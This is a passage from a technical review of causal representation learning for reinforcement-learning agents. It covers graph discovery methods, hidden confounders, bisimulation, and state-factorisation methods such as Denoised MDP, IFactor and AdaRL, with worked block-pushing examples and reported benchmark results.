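For example, let next B = B + 0.5R + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Suppose R has a variance of 4 in the data once the other variables are fixed. Leaving out R raises the variance of the prediction error from 1 to 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the score for R is ½ ln 2 = 0.35. Leaving out the lamp doesn't change the error, so its score is 0. But if the behaviour policy always keeps the red block near one spot, so that R's remaining variance is only 0.04, the score for R falls to ½ ln 1.01 = 0.005. A threshold of 0.01 would then delete the arrow from R to next B, even though it is real. Data from a narrow policy can therefore make the method miss causal links between objects, as well as the effects of the motor.

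Wang, Xiao and colleagues prove that one such test is enough for each arrow if the agent observes the whole state, variables affect each other only from one step to the next, and their next values are independent of each other given the past. The list must also contain no redundant variables, such as both the joint angles of an arm and the position of its gripper. Each would make the other unnecessary for prediction, so the tests could discard both.

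Training a separate network for every pair of variables would take 529 networks for 23 variables. CDL trains only 23, one for each next variable, by using masks:

1. The network turns the action and each current variable into its own list of features.
2. A mask sets the features of any variable it should ignore to minus infinity.
3. The network takes the largest value at each position across the lists, so the masked variables have no influence.
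4. It predicts the next value of its variable from the result.

Masking nothing gives the numerator of the ratio, masking one variable gives the denominator, and masking everything except the direct causes gives the final causal model.

On simulated chemistry tasks with ten objects, CDL classified between 99.1% and 100% of possible arrows correctly. On a simulated table with a robot arm, three objects and three moving markers, it got 90.2% of 552 possible arrows right, making about 54 mistakes. A method that learned its masks by penalising the number of arrows got 84.4%. These percentages count absent arrows as well as real ones, so a method can score well while missing many real arrows. If only one in ten possible arrows existed, a program that predicted no arrows would score 90%.

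The choice of data made a small difference. Wang, Xiao and colleagues rewarded the exploring agent for finding transitions that the full model predicted better than the causal one, since such transitions suggest a mistake in the graph. With 1.8 million transitions, accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 89.1% when the agent used randomly chosen skills such as reaching and pushing.

A penalty on the number of arrows is simpler than a test for each one, but its strength is hard to set. A strong penalty removes arrows that matter only in rare events, such as collisions, while a weak one keeps accidental correlations. Some newer methods avoid a strict choice between keeping and deleting an arrow. *CausalGDP* (2026) first finds a graph, including arrows into the reward, with NOTEARS, a program that searches for loop-free graphs by continuous optimisation. It then converts the graph into masks with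 values between 0 and 1. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) learns a probability for every arrow and samples masks accordingly, so the model uses an uncertain arrow in some predictions and not in others.

### The circular problem

An agent with a camera does not have the variables that these methods test. According to Wang's slides, the methods in the group's earlier work on abstraction, exploration and skills "assume state factors are given".

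Suppose a network has learned the mixed coordinates P and Q, and CDL then tests them. In the earlier example of mechanism sparsity, P and Q predicted as well as R and B but needed six arrows instead of four. CDL would find all six, which is the correct graph for P and Q. The only sign of trouble would be the large number of arrows, and the program would have to try other sets of variables, each with its own graph, to find out that fewer were possible.

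The problem is therefore circular, because the program needs the variables to find the graph and the graph to choose between sets of variables. A model can in principle learn both at once, but training it is hard. The first design by Brehmer and colleagues got stuck on wrong graphs even though it had counterfactual pairs.

Many methods for video avoid the circularity by finding objects first. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) assumes that the causal variables are the slots of an object encoder, plus one for the environment. It then derives the graph from how strongly the network links the slots when it predicts the next frame. The assumption is reasonable for a table with separate blocks, but one slot can mix an object's position, speed and colour, so an arrow between two slots does not show which property affects which. If the encoder merges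 two blocks into one slot, no graph over the slots can represent them separately.

Independent actions can also help a model separate the parts of a scene. Wang describes a factored latent action model, which learns from video without action labels. It divides each frame's encoding into a fixed number of parts and infers a hidden action for each part from the change between frames. These hidden actions can carry only a little information, so they can't copy the next frame. When several agents in a grid game moved independently, the model gave each its own part, and changing one hidden action moved one agent without affecting the others. The model merged two agents when they had the same actions and the number of parts was small.

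The approach suits traffic or multiplayer games better than the table, where only the gripper acts on its own. The blocks move only when something pushes them, so they have no actions of their own to distinguish them.

### Contacts and changing objects

Even with the right variables, a fixed graph is a poor fit for trajectories, as it was for mechanism sparsity. If any two of five blocks can collide, the graph needs 20 arrows, but a frame with a single collision needs only two, one in each direction. Lei and colleagues point out that such a dense graph does little to help the agent decide what matters now.

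Their model, SPARTAN, builds a new graph at every step. It is a transformer, a network that uses attention to gather information about each object from the others. Ordinary attention can give some weight to every object, even irrelevant ones. SPARTAN makes each link either on or off, and training removes links as long as the predictions stay about as accurate as those of a fully connected network. Because information can pass through an intermediate object, SPARTAN counts every path between two objects, direct or indirect.

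The table compares the average number of errors per graph, measured as structural Hamming distance. CREATE is a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons.

| Model | Pong with interventions | CREATE | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN, a new graph at each step | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | Not applicable |

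The comparison favours the ordinary transformer, because Lei and colleagues used the true graphs to choose the best cut-off for its attention weights. The transformer's predictions were nearly as accurate as SPARTAN's, and slightly more accurate on traffic, so good prediction again did not guarantee a good graph. But a fixed graph is not always a handicap. In Pong, where the arrows rarely change, removing irrelevant objects changed the fixed-graph model's prediction error by 22%, compared with 1,140% for the ordinary transformer. In CREATE, where the arrows change more often, that model's error changed by 74%.

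A separate graph for every step does not show when the same arrows will apply again. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) instead divides all state-action combinations into groups and learns one graph for each group. In its example, only objects in the same room matter to a home robot while the door is closed. Grouping situations by whether the lights are on would be useless, because every object matters in both groups.

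Hwang and colleagues' program encodes each state and action, matches the result to the nearest of several learned codes, and converts that code into a mask for the prediction. They prove that, for any given division into groups, the graphs that best balance accuracy against the number of arrows are the true ones, if the penalty on arrows is small enough and the usual causal assumptions hold. The state variables must again be known in advance. Many codes can also collapse into one during training, a common problem with this type of network.

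A graph of fixed size cannot handle a changing number of objects, so Lei and colleagues could not use one for traffic, where vehicles come and go. Yang, Sun and Zhao propose one shared function for every pair of objects, with each object's type, such as gripper or rigid object, as part of the input. Adding a fourth object raises the number of ordered pairs from six to twelve, which adds calculations but no parameters. Their design also generates the graph from the action. A push would create arrows from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue one, while a grasp might remove the second arrow. Yang, Sun and Zhao describe experiments to test this but report no results yet.

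None of these designs overcomes the limit imposed by the camera's frame rate. In the Do-JEPA experiments, even exact counterfactual pairs stopped revealing the direct arrows in the causal graph once several causal steps occurred between two frames.

### Hidden common causes

Graph learners also make mistakes if a cause is missing from the list of variables. Suppose the table tilts slowly and nobody records the tilt. Both blocks drift in the same direction, so the red block's position helps predict where the blue one will go next, even if they never touch. A test would therefore produce a false arrow from R to B. As *Causal Reinforcement Learning* explains, an omitted cause of several variables breaks the usual factorisation into mechanisms, and adding that cause as a variable restores the factorisation.

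Random actions solve this problem only for the arrows that start at the motor. The arrow from the red block to the other block is still affected, because the agent never randomised the red block itself.

*DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned graph as a stand-in for hidden causes. It studies agents that receive a state and a goal, such as a target position for an object. A hidden factor, such as the object's shape, can affect both, so a policy trained on cubes may learn a relation between state and goal that fails for spheres. If the data recorded shape, the standard correction, backdoor adjustment, would be to calculate the result for each shape and average the results, weighted by how common each shape is.

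Because shape is missing, DSAP averages over graphs instead. It first learns a graph of the dynamics by least squares, with penalties on the number of arrows and on loops. It then samples several graphs, passes the state's features through each one, and averages the results into a summary of the state. The policy receives this summary, the graph and the goal, and DSAP averages the policy's actions over several samples.

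On the manipulation tasks, DSAP classified 93.7% of possible arrows correctly, compared with 89.9% for CDL and 82.3% for GRADER, an earlier method that also learns a graph. The next table gives success rates on tests that differed from training. In these tests, the object to lift was a sphere, the surface to wipe had more friction, and the blocks to stack had new shapes and colours, with an extra, immovable block nearby.

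| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| GRADER | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| CDL | 77.6% | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| ICIN, an earlier method that assumes the true graph | 90.1% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP without the state summary | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

The wrong graph lowered success on all three tasks, so the content of the graph matters. But ICIN did worse than DSAP despite having the true graph, so how an agent uses the graph matters too. DSAP's lead over GRADER on stacking is small compared with the variation between training runs.

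It is less clear that DSAP removes the influence of the hidden factor. The adjustment needs a stand-in that varies with that factor. An agent that has handled only cubes has no data on how the graph would differ for spheres, so averaging over sampled graphs is not the same as averaging over shapes. The identifiability theorem for the graph also assumes that the agent observes every state variable. The results are better evidence that a graph-based summary holds up when conditions change. Wang, Zhao and colleagues call the need for separate state variables their key limitation, and suggest that models trained on both images and text could divide the scene into such variables.

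### Graphs from experts and language models

An engineer who knows the system can draw the graph, and data can then test it. Bareinboim and colleagues explain how a graph's missing arrows imply conditional independences. In the graph G → R → B, for example, the gripper's current position should not help predict the next B given the current R and B. If it does, the graph or the list of variables is wrong. However, the test can't detect unnecessary arrows. A graph with every possible arrow implies no independences, so no data can contradict it this way.

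Experts may contribute most by ruling out arrows. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested this with PC, a standard program that finds causal graphs through independence tests. On a Swedish traffic dataset, giving PC an expert's list of absent arrows made the arrows it found more reliable, without making it miss more real ones. Lists derived from language models helped less consistently, possibly because they ruled out some real arrows.

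Language models can also propose whole graphs from descriptions. *NoisyCausal* (2026) tested this on 1,000 texts with known graphs. GPT-4, a model from 2023, achieved an F1 score above 85 out of 100 on clean texts, while smaller Llama models did much worse. For a graph with 20 arrows, a score of 85 could mean 17 correct arrows, three missing and three false. The newest models may well do better, but the task is easier than an agent's because each text describes the situation in words.

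Language models can also score well on well-known graphs because they have memorized them. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) asks three language models for the probability that each arrow exists and for their confidence in its direction. It leaves out the names of standard benchmarks and renames their variables to make it harder for the models to recite a published answer.

Experiments can correct a causal graph proposed by a language model. In *IGDA* (2025), the model guesses a graph, receives the results of experiments on selected arrows, and revises its guesses about the rest. It recovered quickly even when its first graph was poor. *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to an agent. Its variables are objects and information about the player, and it uses interventions to confirm the arrows.

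These methods could greatly reduce the number of experiments a robot needs, since a language model can guess that a lamp does not push blocks. But they start from named variables. Neither an engineer nor a language model can infer much about what causes "coordinate 37" of a learned encoding until someone works out what it represents. General knowledge is also not enough to determine whether the gripper is touching the red block in a particular frame.

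### Which part of the model needs which guarantee

A complete causal world model has to recover objects, a causal graph, the effects of actions and a way to score results. Kori and Russo argue that each part needs its own guarantee. The table adapts some of their conditions to the two blocks.

| Part of the model | Differences that do no harm | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Red and blue blocks in the opposite order | Each object keeps its own slot |
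| Properties of an object | Rescaling or mixing within one property | Position and colour stay separate if the model names them |
| Graph learned from observation alone | Some arrows may point either way | The same pairs of variables are linked, with the same pattern of unlinked causes sharing an effect |
| Effects of actions | Same relabelling as the objects | The data contain each action, with no hidden common cause of action and outcome |
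| Reward | Same relabelling as the objects | Each action in each state keeps its value |

The guarantees combine only if every part of the model uses the same relabelling. Suppose one model stores the red block first and another stores the blue block first. Both lead to the same best policy if the second model also swaps the blocks in its actions and reward. But if its reward still uses the position in the old slot, the agent will move the wrong block, even though the model's objects, graph and predictions may each be correct.

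Kori and Russo conclude that a model should aim for the weakest guarantee that preserves the task. An agent that only needs to plan on the familiar table could use P and Q, if its transition model and reward use them too. It would need R and B separately to relearn one mechanism after someone fills the blue block with lead, or to use an engineer's graph of the two blocks.

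## Learning only the part of the state that the task needs

Planning for one familiar goal does not require a separate coordinate for every causal variable. Many researchers therefore try to learn only the part of the state that affects the reward, or only the part that behaves the same way in every environment. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) explains that such a representation slows learning if it keeps too much information and makes the best policy impossible to learn if it keeps too little.

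An experiment in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) shows the problem with keeping too much of the state. A simulated cheetah learned to run using world models of half, normal and double size. The size of the model hardly mattered when the background was plain, but when it was complex, features irrelevant to the task took up most of the model's capacity.

Suppose the reward depends only on the blue block's position. The agent then needs B, R and G but not the lamp, because only B, R and G are causal ancestors of the reward, meaning that a path of arrows leads from each of them to the reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from CartPole, a simulation in which a cart balances a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their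 velocities.

An agent with the causal graph could read the ancestors off it. Without the graph, the agent needs some other sign of what matters.

### What stays the same across environments

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues compare several environments that form a family of block Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. In a family of block MDPs, the environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and reward, but each has its own map from hidden states to observations. Every observation must identify a single hidden state.

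Suppose the reward equals B, and someone has wired the lamp to get brighter as the blue block moves. The agent reads the lamp's brightness exactly but the block's position with a small error. The wiring differs between rooms.

| | Room 1: L = B | Room 2: L = 2B | New room: L = 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per unit of B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward per unit of L | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In Room 1 alone, the lamp predicts the reward better than the block does, because the lamp's reading has no error. A program trained only there would rely on the lamp, and in the new room it would predict three times the true reward. Data from both training rooms show that the lamp is a false cue, because only the block keeps the same relation to the reward in both.

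A second room helps rule out a misleading cue only if that cue behaves differently there. If both rooms had the same wiring, the lamp would look as reliable as the block. If the lamp's wiring differed but a dial on the wall followed the block the same way in both rooms, the comparison would rule out the lamp but not the dial. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a car trained in sunny California, which might learn that a blue sky means safety. Data from a second sunny city would not correct this.

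If the agent already has a list of variables, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues search it with invariant causal prediction, an existing statistical method that looks for variables whose relation to a target stays the same in every environment. The search starts with the reward as the target, then uses each variable it finds as the next target, and stops when it finds nothing new. On the table, it would go from the reward to B, R and then G. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that the full set of the reward's ancestors is a sufficient state in every environment of the family. However, this version assumes linear relations, and search time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

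For pictures, they train one encoder for the shared state and another for whatever is specific to each environment. A classifier tries to guess the environment from the shared encoding. Training the shared encoder minimises

picture error + α × reward error − β × H,

where the picture error measures how badly the model predicts the next frame, α and β are weights, and H is the entropy of the classifier's guess. H is highest when the classifier has no idea which environment a picture came from, so this term removes the signs of any particular environment.

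In one test, the program had to model the simulated cheetah against background colours it had not seen in training. Its prediction error was lower after training on two colours than after training on one or pooling the two without the classifier. Another test used CartPole with measurements instead of pictures. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues added false cues equal to the true state multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. They also added noise to the true state, which made an agent more likely to rely on the false cues. When the multiplier changed to 3, their agent lost much less performance than one trained on the pooled data.

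Training against the classifier can also remove information that the agent needs. If the blue block is usually on the left in Room 1 and on the right in Room 2, its position helps the classifier identify the room. Training then penalises the encoder for keeping B, even though the reward depends on it. The method also needs a label for the environment of each recording, and an agent that has always worked in one room has only one label.

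*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports that a later algorithm, CausalPPO, closed between 99.8% and 100% of the performance gap that false cues caused on CartPole. But CausalPPO is built to ignore those cues, so its success is evidence of how much harm they do and little evidence of whether a program could find them.

*Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* presents CMID, a method that works without environment labels. It trains the coordinates to be independent of each other given the history of encodings and actions. In its tests, the agent controlled one of two simulated bodies that needed different policies, and colour mostly indicated which one. When the experimenters reversed this correlation, CMID lost little or no performance. Unlike the shared encoder, CMID can keep colour as a feature, as long as it stays separate from body shape. CMID was designed for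 accidental correlations, and causal relations such as collisions remain an open problem.

### Grouping situations by their future rewards

Rewards can indicate which differences between pictures matter. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Two scenes that differ only in the lamp's brightness are bisimilar if the lamp affects neither the reward nor the movement of the blocks.

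Exact equality is too strict for continuous states, so researchers use a distance:

d(i, j) = max over actions of [(1 − c) × |rᵢ − rⱼ| + c × W(next state from i, next state from j)].

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one probability distribution into the other. W measures movement using d itself, so d depends on the whole future.

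Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It takes pairs of recorded moments, encodes them as zᵢ and zⱼ, and minimises

(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW)²,

where γ is the discount factor. The distance between two encodings should therefore equal the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next encodings. DBC drops the maximum over actions and uses the actions that the agent actually took.

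For example, let the reward be 1 whenever the blue block is on its mark and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Suppose nothing is random, and the policy moves the block one push closer to the mark at each step, then leaves it there once it arrives.

| Scenes compared | Difference in reward | Discounted distance between next scenes | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the mark, one push away | 1 | 0 | 1 |
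| On the mark, two pushes away | 1 | 0.9 × 1 | 1.9 |
| One push away, two pushes away | 0 | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |

A single coordinate with the values 0, 1 and 1.9 reproduces all three distances. It indicates how long the agent must wait for its reward, and it combines the positions of the gripper and both blocks into one number. The encoding therefore leaves out the lamp, but it also no longer represents the causal variables separately.

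The policy-based distance can also be 0 between scenes that need different actions. Suppose the block is one push to the left of the mark in one scene and one push to the right in another. Both scenes have reward 0 now and reward 1 after the policy's next action, so their distance is 0, even though the block must be pushed right in the first scene and left in the second. The original distance gives them a nonzero distance because it compares the same action in both scenes. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) points out that practical methods generally lose the original guarantee for this reason. In DBC, the network that estimates the value of each action also adjusts the encoder, which may restore some of the missing information.

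DBC also has nothing to learn from when rewards are rare, until the agent succeeds by chance. If the agent has never moved the blue block onto its mark, every recorded reward is 0, and the DBC loss is zero when all pictures have the same encoding.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC in a driving simulator with 20 other vehicles and a 300-degree view from five cameras. After 100,000 training steps, DBC succeeded in 24% of episodes, compared with 17% for DeepMDP, an earlier method that also makes its predictions in the encoding, and 12% for an agent without a separate representation loss. DBC drove 179 metres on average, DeepMDP 107 and the third agent 123. However, DBC's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's, and the training curves came from only three runs.

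More recent methods change what the distance compares. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a joint-embedding world model. A second encoder maps the model's encoding into a smaller space, where the agent plans and where distances should reflect rewards and dynamics. The second encoder is meant to remove visual details that the first keeps, but the distance still depends on the current policy.

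*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) instead bases the similarity between states on what the agent can control, now or later. This encoding does not depend on a particular reward, so a robot could start learning it before receiving any. But an encoding based only on control could leave out a traffic light, which a driver cannot change but has to obey.

### Sorting the state by control and reward

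Parts of the state can be grouped by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect the reward. The table shows the four resulting groups, with a driving example from *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The car's speed, position and direction | Music and air conditioning |
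| Not controllable | Surrounding vehicles and weather | Distant scenery |

Wang, Du and colleagues proposed keeping only the parts of the state that are both controllable and relevant to the reward. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The weather affects how much light comes in, but it can be left out because opening the curtain is the best action whatever the weather.

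Their model, the Denoised MDP, has three parts. The part x responds to actions, y changes on its own, and z can depend on everything but affects neither x, y nor the reward. The total reward is

r = rₓ(x) + r_y(y).

No action changes y, so r_y contributes the same amount whatever the agent does. A policy based on x alone can therefore be optimal. The Counterfactual Quotient Model similarly relies on terms that cancel when actions are compared.

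The assumption that the reward is a sum of separate terms is essential. Suppose a driver earns 1 for crossing at a green light, loses 10 for crossing at a red one, and gets 0 for waiting. The light's colour determines whether crossing is better than waiting. If the light only added its own term to the reward, the difference between crossing and waiting would be the same for both colours. The model can still represent this task by putting the light into x, but x then contains something the driver cannot control.

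Putting the whole state into x would also fit any data, so training has to keep x small. The loss is

reconstruction error + α × (Kₓ + βK_y + βK_z),

where each K measures how much information that part takes from the current picture beyond what the model had already predicted. With β below 1, storing information in x costs more than storing it in y or z. A video playing behind the robot therefore ends up in y if it has no influence on the robot.

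Wang, Du and colleagues mostly tested a simpler version without z, which trained faster and sometimes performed better. This version separates out what the agent cannot control, but not things like the music in the car. On a simulated desk with flickering lights, a shaking camera and a television, it kept the robot arm, the button and the green tint of the screen, and treated the television programme as noise. Its encoding also helped a second network predict the arm's joint positions, a task without reward, so removing distractions can help with more than one task on the same robot.

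*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), however, reports that Denoised MDP had higher variance and only moderate performance in scenes with distractions.

### What IFactor proves

IFactor, a method by Liu, Huang and colleagues, models all four groups and allows them to influence one another. In traffic, for example, the driver does not control the other cars, but they may brake or give way in response to the driver. IFactor gives the policy both groups that affect the reward.

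Its definition of control covers only a single step, so on a table filmed at a high frame rate, the gripper counts as controllable and the blocks as uncontrollable but relevant. This classification is counterintuitive but doesn't harm the policy, which receives both groups.

IFactor learns to reconstruct the pictures and rewards, with a separate limit on the information in each group. It can also use two further training terms:

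- λ₁ × [I(future reward; relevant groups) − I(future reward; irrelevant groups)]
- λ₂ × [I(last action; controllable groups) − I(last action; uncontrollable groups)]

I is mutual information given the past, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training maximises both terms, so the relevant groups come to encode information about future reward, and the controllable groups information about the last action.

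The theorem establishes block-wise identifiability, meaning that an invertible function relates each true group to the corresponding learned group. This is weaker than component-wise recovery. Since the two blocks on the table belong to the same group, IFactor can store them as R and B or as the rotated coordinates P and Q, but it cannot mix either block with the gripper or the lamp.

The proof assumes that the picture and the total future reward together are a smooth, invertible function of the hidden state and any other influences on the reward. The slopes of this function must vary enough between states, which rules out linear functions. Variables may influence each other only from one step to the next. The program uses the actions and rewards already in the trajectory, so no one has to supply variable values or intervention targets.

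On synthetic data with four groups of two hidden variables, IFactor achieved an average R² of 0.98 between the true and learned groups, compared with 0.34 for Denoised MDP. However, Liu, Huang and colleagues generated the data to meet IFactor's assumptions, not those of Denoised MDP.

IFactor separated the variables less well on images. In a CartPole scene with a second, irrelevant cart and a green light, the average R² was 0.80 when the true values predicted the learned ones and 0.86 when the learned values predicted the true ones. The cart's position and the pole's angle belonged to different groups, but the R² between one variable and the coordinates learned for the other reached 0.55. When Liu, Huang and colleagues treated the two as a single relevant group, its R² rose to at least 0.93. IFactor separated the useful cart and pole from the distractions better than from each other.

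In the experiment with the desk and television, the task was to turn the screen green by pressing a button, and the reward depended on how green the screen was. Yet IFactor classed the greenness as irrelevant, because it added nothing to the prediction of future reward once the state of the arm and the button was included. A policy that used only the relevant groups did better than policies that used either more of the state or less.

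This is efficient while the button works. If it broke, an agent that ignored the screen could keep pressing without noticing that nothing had changed. The result also conflicts with the causal definition, which counts the greenness as relevant because it directly affects the reward. CDL's tests can fail for the same reason when the list contains redundant variables.

The next table averages the scores that Liu, Huang and colleagues report for three simulated movement tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. Most of the comparison scores originally came from Wang, Du and colleagues.

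| Method | No distraction | Video background | Video and noisy sensor | Video and shaking camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFactor | 921 | 818 | 665 | 559 |
| Denoised MDP | 801 | 588 | 541 | 266 |
| DreamerPro | 889 | 610 | 350 | 398 |
| Dreamer | 848 | 224 | 216 | 125 |
| CURL | 417 | 476 | 381 | 416 |
| DBC | 297 | 183 | 111 | 97 |

Dreamer is trained to reconstruct the whole picture, and its score falls sharply when a video plays in the background. IFactor does best in every column, which is good evidence that sorting the state helps an agent ignore distractions. But DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer that neither reconstructs pictures nor sorts the state, beats Denoised MDP in three of the four columns. CURL, which trains its encoder on randomly cropped copies of each picture, also beats Denoised MDP when the camera shakes. Cropping imitates a shaking camera, so CURL's training in effect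 gives it information about this distraction.

DBC scores below Dreamer in every column, even though its purpose is to ignore irrelevant backgrounds. However, DBC learns without planning in a world model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its distance measure. IFactor's scores come from only three runs per task. Its designers also adjusted the limits on the four groups to the amount of noise in each test, and these settings would not be known in advance for a robot in a new building.

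### Small summaries of what has changed

IFactor builds on *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (2021), in which Huang, Lu and colleagues look for the fewest hidden variables that contain all the information needed to choose actions. Their program learns a model of how the variables, observations, actions and rewards affect each other, and keeps the variables that affect present or future reward, directly or through other variables. It uses sequences of observations instead of single pictures.

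In a racing game and a three-dimensional shooting game, policies that used these reduced states performed clearly better and could also learn from trajectories generated by the model. According to Liu, Huang and colleagues, the original identifiability result covers only linear systems with Gaussian noise, which excludes most systems that involve cameras or collisions. IFactor extended the idea to nonlinear systems, but it guarantees only that the groups of variables can be identified, not the individual variables within each group.

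A state that is sufficient for one environment may stop working when the environment changes. *AdaRL* (2021) therefore adds a few parameters, called change factors, that describe how the dynamics, observation map or reward differ between environments. It learns the change factors and the shared part of the model from several source environments, and trains a policy that takes the change factors as an additional input.

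Suppose a push of length p moves the blue block by θp, where θ is the change factor. In training, θ ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, and it is 0.5 for the usual block. If someone fills the block with lead and a 10 cm push now moves it only 2 cm, the agent estimates θ = 0.2. To move the block 4 cm, it now has to push 20 cm instead of 8 cm. The policy already adjusts the push to θ, so the agent needs a few test pushes to estimate θ but no further training.

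Causal models are attractive because they allow this kind of local adaptation, which does not require a separate coordinate for everything in the scene. But a single number cannot describe a magnet or a third block that appears for the first time. *AdaRL* leaves data from outside the training range and transfer between different Atari games to future work.

*Towards generalizable reinforcement learning via causality-guided self-adaptive representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents CSR, a method for adapting to new objects. In the game CoinRun, for example, harder levels can contain enemies that never appeared in training. CSR determines whether a change affects only how known variables behave or requires new variables. It then locates the change and adjusts the relevant part of its causal model, adding state variables if necessary.

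CSR also aims for a stronger guarantee than IFactor. A theorem in the 2024 version gives conditions for recovering each state variable separately and, under the usual assumptions, the causal graph. One condition is that the learned variables are independent of each other given the previous state. As with A-JEPA, a collision between two frames can violate this. The theory also covers newly added variables. For change factors in nonlinear systems, Yang, Huang and colleagues discuss why a proof is difficult and rely partly on experiments, in which the learned factors rose or fell consistently with the true ones.

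CSR adapted to new versions of CartPole, CoinRun and Atari games from a few samples, and outperformed the leading earlier methods across a wide range of changes. It can also add variables, whereas AdaRL's set of variables stays fixed. However, a high score in CoinRun does not show that an added variable represents the new enemy. The variable could combine the enemy's position with the agent's speed and still help the agent decide when to jump.

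### When the goal changes

Learning only the part of the state that the task needs is easier than learning all of it because most trajectories already include actions and rewards. Bisimulation and IFactor need neither counterfactual pairs nor an intervention on every variable. They also avoid using capacity on details such as clouds or television programmes. How much they can leave out depends on the task, because an encoding for a reward has to include all of that reward's causal ancestors.

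| Reward used in training | Variables the encoding must keep | Other goals for which it is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the gripper | G | None involving the blocks |
| Position of the red block | G, R | Moving the gripper |
| Position of the blue block | G, R, B | Moving the gripper or the red block |

For the last reward, the agent can ignore only the lamp. When most objects in a scene can affect one another, almost all of the state may matter.

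Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that an exact bisimulation encoding learned for one reward can be used for another if everything that causes the new reward also causes the old one. They trained an encoder on a walking task, froze it, and used it to learn standing and running. They also warn that an encoder trained on walking would not help a robot pick up objects, because it would have learned to ignore them.

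An encoder trained first on a reward for the red block may discard all information about the blue block. If the agent is later rewarded for moving the blue block, it must retrain the encoder on images. It can reuse old recordings only if it kept the images, not just their encodings. Training on several rewards at once would preserve more variables, but someone has to think of those rewards in advance.

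An encoding that keeps all the right information may still be awkward to reuse if it mixes the variables. *DSReg* (2026) points out that a controller that moves one object, or a monitor that watches one factor, works with only a few variables at a time. A safety monitor that has to stop the robot when the blue block comes within 5 cm of the table's edge could read that distance directly from B. It would have to learn the combination (Q − P)/√2 to get the distance from P and Q, and it might not be able to recover the distance at all from a bisimulation coordinate for waiting time.

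## Whether recovered causal variables make agents better

Researchers who recover variables from images compare a method's output with the variables' true values, using a measure such as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), while those who train agents measure return, the total reward an agent collects. An encoding can have a low MCC and still support a perfect policy, so a higher MCC is not by itself evidence of a better agent.

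### A mixed encoding can still be complete

Suppose G, R, B and L are independent with variance 1, and the reward depends only on the blue block. One encoder stores four mixtures:

- z₁ = (G + R + B + L)/2
- z₂ = (G + R − B − L)/2
- z₃ = (G − R + B − L)/2
- z₄ = (G − R − B + L)/2

Each coordinate has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every variable, so the MCC is 0.5. A second encoder stores G, R and L exactly but has random noise in place of B, which gives it an MCC of 0.75. An agent with the first encoder can compute B = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄)/2 with a single network layer, but an agent with the second encoder cannot find the blue block. A network with more layers can also undo a curved mixture, if the mixture is invertible and the agent has enough data. PLDM is a real example of a mixed encoding that held nearly the whole state of the cube task, with an MCC of only 0.485.

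Mixing need not harm planning either. Klindt and colleagues prove that if an encoding is a rotation of the true state, and the costs stay the same under rotation, planning with the encoding gives the same plan at the same cost as planning with the true state. Distance to a goal stays the same under rotation if the encoder also encodes the goal, since P and Q give the same distances as R and B. A cost that depends on the blue block alone changes under rotation, so the planner would need a new formula for it in terms of P and Q.

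Separate causal variables should matter most when something changes and the agent has little time to relearn. Testing this requires environments in which an experimenter can change one cause without changing the others.

### Environments for changing one cause

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) is such an environment, in which a simulated three-fingered robot arranges blocks into a target shape. The experimenter can intervene on gravity, friction, the goal, and the size, mass, colour and position of the blocks. The agent receives either a list of measurements or six pictures, three of the scene and three of the goal. Its reward is the fraction of the target shape that the blocks fill.

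Every adjustable quantity has two separate ranges, A and B. An experimenter can train an agent with everything in range A, then move only the blocks' mass to range B. If the agent fails, the change in mass is responsible. Ahmed and colleagues contrast this with Atari games, where nobody knows how much causal structure two games share. Some of these interventions are possible only in the simulator, since an experimenter can't change gravity for a real robot.

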